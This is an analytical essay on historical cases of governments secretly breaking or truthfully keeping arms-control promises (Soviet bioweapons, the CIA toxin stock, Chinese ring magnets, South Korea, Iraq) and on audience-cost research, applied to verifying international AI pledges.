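Soviet work on biological weapons went on at 40 to 50 sites under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and under Biopreparat, a new organisation that appeared to be civilian. By 1990, Leitenberg writes, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of being ordered to.

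Most people inside the institutes were also given a cover story. According to CISSM, Biopreparat had an "open legend", that an institute did civilian work, and a "closed legend", that it studied defence against germs. Only staff with a special clearance were officially told that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance. Igor Domaradski, one of the programme's senior scientists, thought that only someone very naive could have failed to guess.

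The West got a strong hint of the programme in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. From 1984 the US government reported to Congress every year that the Soviet Union was breaking the convention (Dybvik 1992, *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program*). But the West had no description of the programme until late October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain.

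Soviet diplomats could recognise the official lie about biological weapons but had too little power to stop telling it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal papers showing that in January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident, and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet denial. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the proposal, and two Central Committee staffers complained that he had "no right to disclose" anything on the subject. Later that year Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, brought Karpov the text of a reply to a British and American protest. According to CISSM, Karpov told him that he knew "none of what is written here is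 true".

The protest came on 14 May 1990. The next day, Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry, sent a letter about the programme to Mikhail Gorbachev and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Two days later, in a car with only their interpreters, Shevardnadze told US Secretary of State James Baker that he did not think the accusation could be true but would check. In August he answered, "We have no biological weapons," using talking points that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office.

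Historians disagree about Gorbachev's role. Leitenberg holds that Politburo papers prove beyond doubt that he knew of an illegal programme while denying it to George Bush and Margaret Thatcher. Hoffman finds his role unclear before Zaikov's letter of May 1990, and adds that Zaikov gave him a slanted account. On either view, Gorbachev's denials after that date were deception. But his officials were also misleading him. Although the Politburo had been discussing how to destroy the stockpiles since November 1986, the defence ministry and Biopreparat kept winning extensions. The case therefore has elements of both deception and internal non-compliance.

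Under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had run until March of that year. He decreed its end in April and promised to dismiss the officers responsible, but never did. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that other officials in Moscow kept saying until mid-September that they had only been developing vaccines and doing other defensive research.

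That month Russia agreed with Britain and the United States on visits to suspect sites. By April 1994 British and American experts had visited five, all non-military, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1994). Visits to military sites were to take place only "on a reciprocal basis", according to a State Department announcement preserved by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Russian negotiators used this condition to demand access to American military medical laboratories abroad. They also wanted both sides to settle a long list of definitions first, much as the test-ban talks of 1963 had stalled over the terms of inspection. The talks ended in 1996, and the defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. According to Zilinskas, senior officials again claimed that the Soviet programme had been purely defensive after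 Vladimir Putin came to power.

### An American renunciation and eleven grams of toxin

Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was honest, but Soviet officials did not believe it. The US Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and handed over laboratories for cancer research. The Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later recalled briefings at which KGB officers assured them that the Americans were still working on biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known this was false, but did not necessarily tell their subordinates.

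From about 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing. The National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but doubts that it changed Soviet policy, partly because the Central Committee papers never mention it. Those papers start in 1986, so they are weak evidence of what anyone believed in 1971. His interviews with former officials are better evidence. Whether or not the operation changed Soviet policy, the president's own agencies were contradicting his true statement.

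In February 1970, Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but a small CIA stock was not destroyed. The CIA had kept toxins at Fort Detrick, the Army's laboratory in Maryland. When investigators came across records of the CIA's project there five years later, people who remembered it thought the Army had destroyed the CIA's stock with its own, but the CIA could find no record confirming this. A search of the agency's storage turned up about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom.

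That was in May 1975, and in September a Senate committee under Frank Church made the discovery the subject of its first televised hearing. *Church Committee Created*, a Senate history, describes the toxin as enough to kill thousands of people. The exhibits in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1975) include a toxin inventory from Fort Detrick dated 17 February 1970, the same month as the order.

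The order to destroy the toxin should have gone from the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to Sidney Gottlieb, the head of technical services, and then to Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge of the toxin. Gordon said he never received it, according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. He moved the toxin to a Washington storeroom that already held other poisons. The agency considered those exempt because it did not intend them as general weapons of war. Time also reported a suggestion that the scientists could not bear to destroy a toxin that took so many shellfish to make.

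This is a fairly clear case of internal non-compliance, since Nixon had ordered the destruction and nothing suggests he knew that any stock survived. The reason for it is less clear. The order may have got lost on the way down, someone may have ignored it, or someone may have decided that it didn't cover small amounts for covert use. A better filing system would keep an order from getting lost, but not from being ignored. Helms called the affair an aberration, "something that happened once, to my knowledge", but his assurance is weak evidence because the agency he had headed lost track of its own poison.

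If a Soviet spy had found the storeroom in 1972, Moscow would have had physical evidence that the American renunciation was false, and would have drawn the wrong conclusion about American policy.

### Who in Beijing knew about the ring magnets

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, agreeing not to help other countries build nuclear weapons. In December 1994, it completed a $70,000 deal to sell Pakistan 5,000 ring magnets, which serve as bearings in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The journalist Bill Gertz, writing for the Hoover Institution, reported that an arm of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation made the magnets. The buyer was the A. Q. Khan Research Laboratory at Kahuta, where no international inspectors checked the work, according to a report in the Congressional Record's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996).

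American eavesdroppers picked up evidence of the sale about a year later, and Gertz published the story in February 1996. Pakistan flatly denied it, but a senator noted that week in the Congressional Record's *Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Third Countries* (1996) that China had not denied it.

China and the United States settled the matter in May 1996 after four months of bitter talks. China admitted nothing but promised not to assist nuclear facilities outside international safeguards, and the United States did not impose sanctions that its law would otherwise have required, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. The State Department said Beijing had assured it that the Chinese government did not know of the sale, according to a news report on ibiblio.

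The assurance may have been true. A $70,000 order is tiny for a national nuclear corporation, and the National Security Archive (2004) suggests that China's leaders could not always control firms in an increasingly complex market economy. But a speaker at the House International Relations Committee's *U.S. Nonproliferation Policy* hearing cited evidence that Chinese officials had known of the transfer and arranged it. Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan* says the government is generally believed to have known about nuclear cooperation with Pakistan, but that does not establish that it knew about this shipment of magnets. American intelligence on the subject was still secret in 2004. The question of who in Beijing knew came up again over the anti-satellite test of 2007.

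Washington's acceptance of the story is weak evidence of what Beijing knew, because the Clinton administration had strong reasons to accept it and would probably have done so whether or not it was true. The administration wanted to avoid a rupture with China, which would have been difficult if it had found that the Chinese government had approved the sale. The State Department had set a precedent in 1992, when the CIA had photographs of what looked like canisters for Chinese M-11 missiles in Pakistan. The department ruled that there was no proof of missiles inside, so it did not have to impose the heavier sanctions.

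The new pledge mattered more than the explanation that came with it, because after May 1996 the Chinese government would find it harder to claim that it didn't know what its own nuclear corporation was doing. Early evidence on whether China kept the pledge was mixed. On 30 August 1996, Washington protested about the alleged delivery of a special furnace and diagnostic equipment to Pakistan, according to a CIA memorandum that the Washington Times obtained and WISE, an anti-nuclear group, summarised. But a year after the pledge, the US arms control agency told Congress that it had no basis for concluding that China had broken it, Rediff reported. China made a separate promise on missile technology in November 2000. The United States imposed sanctions the following September, after what the Congressional Research Service (2002) called an apparent violation.

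South Korea's government also blamed people further down, but inspectors could test parts of its account. In August 2004, it told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 and that it had learned of this only in June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that samples and modelling supported the claim that the work was small, about 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. But inspectors also counted at least ten related experiments going back to 1993 and found some uranium processing that the declaration had left out. In 1997, swabs from a reactor site in Seoul had already picked up particles containing plutonium from a 1982 experiment, which South Korea acknowledged only in March 2004. Inspectors could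 not tell from swabs who had authorised any of this. South Korea said that the institute's president alone had approved the laser work, while diplomats told The Independent that the scientists were government employees in a government facility. The state had also refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, before the date on which it said it learned of the enrichment. The IAEA's board called the failure to report a serious concern but found no sign that the work had continued. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) complained that Iran got much harsher treatment for similar failures.

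### Iraq's true denial

Saddam Hussein's government told the United Nations in December 2002 that it had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The statement was true, but few foreign intelligence services believed it. They had reason to doubt it, since Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and after the Gulf War of 1991 it hid a biological weapons programme from UN inspectors for four years.

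Charles Duelfer, who led the later stages of the American weapons search after the invasion of March 2003, reported in the autumn of 2004 that Iraq had secretly destroyed its remaining chemical stocks in 1991 and given up its biological weapons programme a few years later. Its nuclear programme had decayed since 1991. Saddam hoped to rebuild some of this capability once sanctions ended, and he wanted Iran to think that he might still have such weapons. Even his senior commanders did not know the truth, and some learned only shortly before the war that they had no such weapons to use.

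Iraq's conduct in 2002 therefore matched its statement, although its leader's intentions were not reassuring. The government could not prove that the weapons were gone because it had destroyed them in secret and without proper records. UN inspectors made more than 700 visits between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stockpiles. American officials tended to take this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

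In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, reported that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost everything they concluded about Iraq's weapons before the war, according to the Arms Control Association. Silberman told reporters that analysts had relied on assumptions from 1991 and had little new information, RFE/RL reported. The commission also wrote, in a passage quoted by Drumheller and Monaghan, that the agencies did not make clear how much of their analysis was assumption. One of the worst sources, an Iraqi in Germany code-named Curveball, had made up a story about mobile germ laboratories. CIA officers had never questioned him themselves before the war.

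The October 2002 intelligence estimate included a warning that the agencies lacked "specific information on many key aspects" of Iraq's programmes, as The Vindicator's *U.S. was 'dead wrong'* pointed out. Little of this doubt appeared in the public case for war. The commission found no sign that officials had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how those officials then used the intelligence.

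The WMD Commission, as people also call it, took up a fair question from the agencies' defenders. How could anyone have concluded that Saddam had no weapons, given that he had used them, lied about them and obstructed inspectors? Perhaps nobody could have. But Bayes' rule shows how far the inspections should have moved an open-minded analyst. Suppose that he started out 90 per cent sure that Iraq was armed, and thought that inspectors visiting an armed Iraq would have a 30 per cent chance of finding nothing. In a disarmed Iraq they would certainly find nothing. After the empty searches, the probability that Iraq was armed falls to

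0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.73.

An analyst who thought Iraq was so good at concealment that inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of missing everything would, after 700 visits, lower his probability that Iraq had the weapons only to 0.89. It is hard to see what an honest Iraq could have done to persuade him. The 0.73 estimate also wrongly favoured the view that Iraq had the weapons. Still, a president given that estimate would have seen more than one chance in four that he was about to invade a country to remove weapons that did not exist.

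### What brought each case to light

| Case | Public position | What was happening | How it came out | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | No biological weapons (1975) | A large offensive programme | Defector, then foreign pressure on a new government | 14 years to the defection, 17 to the admission |
| CIA | Renunciation of toxins (1970) | An agency kept a small stock | The agency's own search, then a Senate hearing | 5 years |
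| China | No help with nuclear weapons (1992) | A state firm sold centrifuge parts | Foreign eavesdropping and a leak to the press | 14 months from the sale |
| South Korea | No undeclared nuclear work | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | Inspectors' samples and a new duty to report | 4 years for the laser enrichment, 22 for the plutonium |
| Iraq | No banned weapons (2002) | The denial was true | A search after the invasion | Nearly 2 years |

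The magnet sale came out fastest, probably because an export involves messages between two countries that a third can intercept. But an intercepted message shows only that the sale took place, unless the people discussing it mention who approved it. The South Korean swabs also couldn't show who had approved the work. Defectors and people testifying under oath can describe who gave the orders, so they are better sources on whether a government lied or an agency disobeyed.

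They are also more likely to be wrong. Curveball made up his story. Alibek, who defected in 1992, gave a broadly accurate account of the Soviet programme, but he also described intercontinental missiles with biological warheads, for which Leitenberg found no evidence. Later defectors and the first foreign visits to Soviet sites in 1991 corroborated Pasechnik's information. Even so, the best evidence on who in the Kremlin had known about the programme came from the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staffer, which historians obtained in 2006, long after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

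Each of these methods works better on some countries than on others. The Church Committee could summon CIA officials and question them on television, although Gottlieb warned that he might refuse to answer. China has no legislature that could do this to its nuclear corporation, so a breach there is more likely to come out through foreign intelligence, and foreign governments choose what to publish. Comparing the number of known American and Chinese breaches therefore may not show which government breaks its word more often.

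### Why the known cases give no base rate

An analyst who knew what share of such promises governments break could start from that share, as the Bayesian examples started from 0.5, and adjust for the case at hand. The historical cases can't be used to estimate it because they aren't a random sample.

Published histories can't show how often governments break promises of restraint unless we have some independent idea of how many breaches stay hidden. For example, if governments secretly broke 20 of 100 promises and half of the breaches came to light, historians might write about all 10 of those but only about 5 of the 80 kept promises, which are less interesting to write about. A reader would find 15 cases and conclude that governments break two promises in three, when the true figure is one in five. If governments instead broke 60 promises, but only 10 breaches came to light and historians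 again wrote about 5 kept promises, the reader would find the same mix of cases, though the true figure would be three in five.

There is no good way to estimate how often states secretly break their pledges. American intelligence understood the Soviet biological programme very poorly until about 1980, in CISSM's judgement, and the Robb–Silberman report said that the agencies knew "disturbingly little" about the nuclear programmes of many dangerous states, as quoted by The Independent. Programmes that were never exposed by someone like the Soviet defector Pasechnik are missing from the record. Recent promises also look better than they should, because any breaches have had less time to surface. If a state began to break an AI pledge in 2024 and kept it secret for as long as the Soviet Union hid its programme before Pasechnik defected, outsiders would learn of it around 2038.

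Kept promises are missing for a more ordinary reason, which is that they get less attention. Britain seems to have dropped its germ weapons programme some years before Nixon acted, without announcing it, and few people have written about how. The US Army's destruction of its stocks is the largest act of restraint in any of these cases, yet the story most readers know is about 11 grams of toxin. The committee that held the hearing on that toxin met mostly behind closed doors, and according to the U.S. Senate's own history, its public sessions highlighted "a few carefully selected cases of misconduct".

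A few cases can still refute a general claim. Biopreparat counts against the claim that a programme with dozens of sites could never stay secret from foreign governments for long, and Iraq counts against the claim that an honest state can always clear its name.

### Where AI resembles biological and nuclear programmes

Biology is the closer parallel in one respect, because the same equipment and skills serve peaceful and military ends. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and Biopreparat's genuine civilian work (about 15 per cent of the total) helped to hide the rest. A covert AI programme would need even less disguise, because ministries, armies and companies already run large models openly, and most statements of restraint so far allow them to. An inspector who found a bomb full of anthrax in 1985 would have known that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, but one who finds a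 large model on a defence ministry's computers would still have to establish what soldiers do with it.

An AI laboratory that wants more chips could also make almost the same argument that Ovchinnikov made to Soviet leaders. Scientists who want money and machines have an interest in telling leaders that a rival is ahead, and secrecy makes such claims hard to check. This is the principal–agent problem again, but here the agent influences the leader's decision to break the promise as well as how others carry out that decision.

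Nuclear programmes and the training of very large models both need scarce hardware and a lot of electricity, but they are less alike once the work is over. Inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, and two stray particles in Seoul revealed an experiment 15 years after it took place. A finished training run leaves no such physical residue. Records of it may survive, but the people who keep them can delete them. A model is also easy to copy, unlike a physical stockpile such as 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

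The Soviet state kept its weapons scientists in closed institutes, each with two KGB departments, whereas much of the most advanced AI work happens in companies whose employees change jobs and talk to journalists. A government would therefore find it hard to keep a very large civilian training effort secret for 14 years. But adapting an existing model for a forbidden military use might take a team no bigger than the 30 people at Vector who had the special clearance.

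An accident could expose a covert AI programme, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk nearly exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The evidence would in some ways be better, because Soviet authorities controlled the hospitals and the city, while an AI agent that breaks into computers abroad leaves traces with victims its owners do not control. Tracing the agent to its source might still be difficult.

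The greatest difference between AI and these earlier programmes may be speed. The Soviet programme took almost two decades to test its 13 agents, so other governments would have had plenty of time to respond even if they had discovered it after five years. An AI model is out of date in much less than five years, so if a breach of an AI pledge took as long to come out as the CIA's toxins did, the model would probably be obsolete by then and it would probably be too late for most of the responses once open to the victims.

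## Experiments and archives on broken promises and on how observers judge them

A leader who makes a public promise takes a risk only if someone would punish him for breaking it. Political scientists have tested this mostly by describing imaginary crises to people and asking what they think of the president. Most of these experiments concern threats. A few concern promises to hold back, which are closer to a pledge on AI, although none of them mentions AI.

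### Voters and a promise to stay out

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs, using surveys of Americans fielded by the polling firm Knowledge Networks. Respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In some versions the US president stays out, and in others he threatens to send troops and then doesn't. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the broken threat should account for any difference in approval. Approval was 16 percentage points lower when the president broke his threat. The penalty was larger when he had escalated further before backing down, and it was especially clear among politically active people.

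When Tomz asked about reasons, 72 per cent said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another. Most of them worried about the country's reputation for resolve, and only a minority mentioned honesty. A president who breaks a promise of restraint may look dishonest but hardly looks weak, so there was reason to expect a smaller penalty.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues ran the closest test in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). In the summer of 2014 they recruited 2,226 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and gave them a similar story about an invasion. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, then sent troops anyway. In other versions he claimed that new information justified the change. Each version had between 365 and 378 readers.

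| What the president said | What he then did | Approval with no explanation | Approval if he cited new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | 51% | – |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | 53% | – |

To isolate the effect of inconsistency on approval, Levy and colleagues compared presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Approval was 12 points lower for presidents who sent troops after promising to stay out than for those who sent them after a threat (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 19 points). Dropping a threat lowered approval by 22 points, so breaking a promise of restraint did about half as much damage as breaking a threat. The 12-point figure may slightly overstate the effect of inconsistency, because the president in the comparison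 group had also warned the invader first, and some respondents may have liked the warning itself.

The last column shows that the penalty for breaking a promise shrank to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when the president said that new intelligence showed intervention to be in the national interest and that military experts agreed. This result is more worrying for anyone who hopes that voters will enforce a pledge on AI, because a leader who broke one could claim that a rival had a secret programme, and voters would have almost no way of checking.

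Levy and colleagues suggest two reasons why respondents judged the president less harshly for breaking the promise than for breaking the threat. Even when given no explanation, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume that he had learned something new when he went in than when he backed down. They may also have heard "would stay out" as "would stay out for now". In 1861 Abraham Lincoln similarly left himself room to act later. He declared in his inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the South. In late April he wrote that he had no purpose to invade Virginia, "as I understand the word invasion", and in July his army fought there, at Manassas.

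The president in the experiment broke his promise openly, and respondents had no reason to think he had been lying when he made it. The 12 points therefore measure the penalty for an open reversal. Deception might bring a larger penalty, but the experiment didn't include any.

Even that penalty is in doubt. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a repeat of the experiment in July and August 2021. The president again lost support for dropping a threat, but not for breaking a promise to stay out. The two results are closer than they look, because the original confidence interval extended down to 4 points and a second survey could easily miss a penalty that small. Americans may also have changed their minds between 2014 and 2021, when their troops were leaving Afghanistan. It is probably safer to assume a penalty somewhat below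 12 points.

### Whether the broken word is what people mind

When a president threatens war and then backs down, voters may disapprove of the retreat or of the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) designed an experiment to separate these reactions, and they call the second a belligerence cost. They concluded that the usual experiments may overstate how much people care about consistency, and that the strength of each reaction varies considerably with the leader's constituency.

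Belligerence costs are hard to find in the figures from Levy and colleagues, where a president who threatened and then fought did about as well as one who stayed out. But the same confusion can arise over a promise of restraint. Someone who hates drones that choose their own targets will object to them whether or not the government ever renounced them, so an observer who sees a protest march can't easily tell how much of the anger is about the broken promise.

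In *Promises or Policies?*, a 2012 working paper published as a journal article in 2014, Chaudoin studied reactions to broken trade agreements. He distinguished a consistency effect, the reaction to a leader breaking his word, from a policy effect, the reaction to what the leader did. Learning that a new trade barrier broke an agreement mattered mainly to people with no opinion on trade barriers, while those already for or against them reacted little. If the same is true of AI, the people most likely to hold a government to a technical pledge, such as a cap on the size of training runs, are those with no opinion on the policy, who are also the least likely to hear that someone has exceeded the cap.

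William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis think voters mostly judge a third thing, competence, meaning whether the leader gets the result people wanted or expected. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) reports that in their experiment, apparent incompetence accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. In their placebo test, some Americans read about a foreign leader who backed down, and they disapproved of him too, although America's reputation was not at stake. Levy and colleagues found instead that worry about whether other countries would believe future American promises explained much of the punishment, and competence explained less.

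If Nomikos is right, the exposure of a secret AI programme would do the country's leader little harm if the programme had given the country an advantage, but could ruin him if it had caused an accident. The broken promise would matter little in either case. If Levy and colleagues are right, breaking the promise would itself bring some penalty, though their evidence on new information suggests that a good explanation can remove most of it.

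Historians of real crises have found even less evidence of audience costs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), examined crises after 1945 and found hardly any. They argued that leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit themselves to acting, and that the public cared more about the policy itself than about whether it matched earlier words. Citizens who cared about national honour did so whether or not the leader had issued a threat. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to think about democratic politics as the theory requires.

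A defender of the theory can reply that leaders who would suffer badly for breaking a promise tend not to make one, so the record will contain few leaders who did suffer for it. Nomikos himself gives this as the reason for using experiments. The reply is fair, but it makes statements about AI harder to interpret, because it implies that leaders will avoid promises so precise that breaking them would do the leaders harm. The loosely worded understanding at Shenzhen is consistent with that.

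### Audiences in a one-party state

Chinese leaders, like American ones, may face a domestic audience. Weeks (2008) argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that many autocrats must answer to people at home, though the punishment can come from a party elite rather than from voters. According to the paper, this depends on whether domestic groups are able and willing to act together against the leader and whether they think badly of backing down. Foreigners must also be able to see that the leader is at risk, which is harder when the elite meets in private.

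*Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, who disapproved when their government made empty threats and commitments. How much this disapproval hurts a government that faces no competitive elections is a separate question.

The Chinese public also seems open to persuasion. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) described a hypothetical conflict with Japan to Chinese respondents in 2015 and tested ways leaders might calm them. Respondents were calmer when leaders threatened economic sanctions instead of force, invoked China's peaceful identity, accepted United Nations mediation or pointed out the economic cost of war. American military threats could make the public more hostile. As with the new-information result in the United States, a government with a suitable explanation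 can escape much of the blame.

Quek and Johnston, who studied a public that might punish its leaders for holding back, also show that public pressure may work against restraint. Where people want their country to have the strongest AI, a leader could lose support by keeping a promise of restraint. A leader who announced such a promise prominently at home would give foreigners slightly better evidence of sincerity, since he would lose support at once.

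Han and Fu's *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, presented in 2025, is the Chinese counterpart to the experiment by Levy and colleagues. They gave Chinese respondents eight versions of a territorial dispute, varying what the government first committed to, what it then did and how it justified itself. They focus mainly on what they call Type II costs, the disapproval that follows when leaders escalate after pledging restraint, whereas earlier research in China had dealt with unfulfilled threats. Their design tests a broken pledge of restraint directly, although a territorial clash, unlike a secret laboratory, is hard to hide from the public.

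### When nobody hears about the breach

In all these experiments, respondents learn at once that the leader has broken his word. This is reasonable for studying invasions, which cannot go unnoticed, but poor for studying covert programmes, because people cannot punish a breach they don't know about. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs in democracies depend on a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out.

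Suppose that a leader is thinking of secretly breaking an AI pledge and expects to stay in office for four more years. Exposure would cost him 12 points of approval, the figure from Levy and colleagues. In each year there is a 10 per cent chance that the programme comes to light, if it hasn't already. The chance of exposure while he is in office is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34, so the expected penalty is

0.34 × 12 = 4.1 points.

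If he could blame new information and lose only 2 points, the expected penalty would fall to 0.7. If voters punished a lie twice as severely as an open reversal, it would rise to 8.3. Raising the yearly chance of exposure to 30 per cent, with the penalty still at 12, would bring it to 9.1. The yearly chances are invented, but for a penalty of any size, the expected penalty is proportional to the overall chance of exposure.

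The four-year limit also matters. Leonid Brezhnev led the Soviet Union when it expanded its biological weapons programme and had been dead for almost seven years when Pasechnik defected. Richard Nixon had been out of office for nine months when the CIA found its shellfish toxin. A leader who expects exposure to take that long can leave the embarrassment to a successor, who may even gain by confessing, as Yeltsin did.

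Larger audience costs can also have the perverse effect of encouraging secrecy. A leader can avoid them by keeping his promise or by hiding the breach better, and a higher penalty makes both more attractive. Some leaders whom a public pledge fails to deter will therefore work harder to hide their actions than they would have without the pledge.

The people best placed to discover the programme may also have approved it. In a one-party state, the elite that could remove the leader may have voted to fund it. In the United States, the few members of Congress briefed on a secret programme may have raised no objection. Neither group will be shocked when the press reveals it. The wider public might be, but in China a foreign newspaper's revelation may never reach most people.

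### What an imaginary crisis leaves out

Survey respondents know for certain what the president promised and did, while real voters hear about it late, from rival politicians who dispute both, and many never hear at all. Marking approval on a seven-point scale is also very different from changing a vote two years later, after a campaign about prices and jobs.

Levy and colleagues deliberately left out whether the intervention succeeded. Nomikos thinks that respondents fill such gaps with guesses, and that researchers then mistake the effect of those guesses for a reaction to the broken promise. He therefore supplied the missing facts, such as whether the Pentagon expected an intervention to work, and found that the size of the audience cost changed with what he told respondents. Applying any single figure, including the 12 points, to another subject is therefore risky.

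The president in these stories also decides alone, and the armed forces carry out his orders. Respondents in the experiment by Levy and colleagues could not blame a laboratory or a drone brigade, because the story contained neither. The experiment therefore does not show whether the public would forgive a leader who said that an agency had disobeyed him. Researchers could easily test this by keeping the broken AI pledge the same and varying only who had authorised the breach and whether the leader had accepted responsibility for the agency in advance.

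Quek, Kohama and Tago (2024), in *Managing the Costs of Backing Down*, asked people in Japan about their country's actual dispute with China. The ways of backing down that reduced the political damage to a leader at home also reduced the damage to reputation. Using a real dispute makes the study less artificial, but the evidence is still about what citizens say. It doesn't show that leaders anticipate the citizens' reaction, or that a foreign government takes it into account.

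Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, point out that people in the adversary state may not recognise the political cost that a leader faces at home, in which case it cannot work as a costly signal. A promise that binds a leader tightly could therefore still fail to reassure people there.

### How leaders and intelligence services read a rival

Archives are better than surveys for finding out what governments notice. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), used some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judged an adversary's long-term intentions. Her cases were Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and then Ronald Reagan. She found that leaders relied on their own theories and on vivid information, including impressions from meetings,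 and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services relied on what they were organised to count, mainly the adversary's weapons and forces.

Both habits can mislead. After his first meeting with Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Reagan's meetings with Gorbachev also persuaded him that he was dealing with a different kind of leader. He was largely right, and American intelligence analysts, watching Soviet forces, reached that conclusion more slowly. Yet the Soviet organisation Biopreparat was developing germ weapons throughout the period of those meetings. A leader can judge a counterpart's general aims correctly without learning whether the counterpart's state is keeping a particular promise.

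The same division is likely to appear over AI. A president who has spent an afternoon with Xi in Shenzhen will have a strong impression of whether Xi meant what he said, while his intelligence agencies will have estimates of Chinese chip stocks. If they disagree, they may both be right, because the president is judging intention and the agencies are judging capability.

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2019), Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min studied the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963, which began when Nikita Khrushchev demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents and used statistical methods to trace how Soviet public statements, private statements and material actions changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve. Material actions had the most influence, followed by private statements and then public statements, which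 were noisier.

That order fits poorly with the theory of audience costs, in which a public statement should count for more than a private one because abandoning it does a government more harm. Officials in a crisis receive so many public statements, aimed at so many audiences, that they struggle to pick out the one that matters, whereas a private message has one intended reader. This puts outside analysts of AI at a disadvantage, because they have the speeches and communiqués while the more informative conversation may take place between two officials and their interpreters.

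The Berlin result has two limits as evidence about restraint. Katagiri and Min studied whether the Soviet Union seemed willing to fight, which a state shows through actions such as moving tanks. A state that is keeping a promise not to build something may have nothing to show. They also measured which signals influenced the White House, not which were true. Their finding need not conflict with Yarhi-Milo's, since she studied long-term intentions and they studied resolve in one crisis, where the material actions were often vivid too (the Berlin Wall went up in August 1961).

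Observers may draw different conclusions from the same costly signal. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, ran two survey experiments with Americans about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals reassured mainly the people who were already least suspicious, so the public became more divided. This can happen even when everyone's arithmetic is correct. In the earlier Bayesian example, a costly step raised the probability of restraint from 0.5 to 0.86 because only one in ten unrestrained states would take it. A more suspicious observer might think that half of them would take it to deceive others, and would then move only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or 0.55. Iraq's empty weapons sites persuaded few officials in Washington for a similar reason.

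### Surveys on AI agreements

Polls on AI mostly measure what people want governments to do. In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults, and 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. This is relevant to Chaudoin's policy effect, because people with such views might object to a secret programme even if no promise forbade it. But the poll does not show whether they expect the other side to cheat, since someone can favour a halt and still expect cheating.

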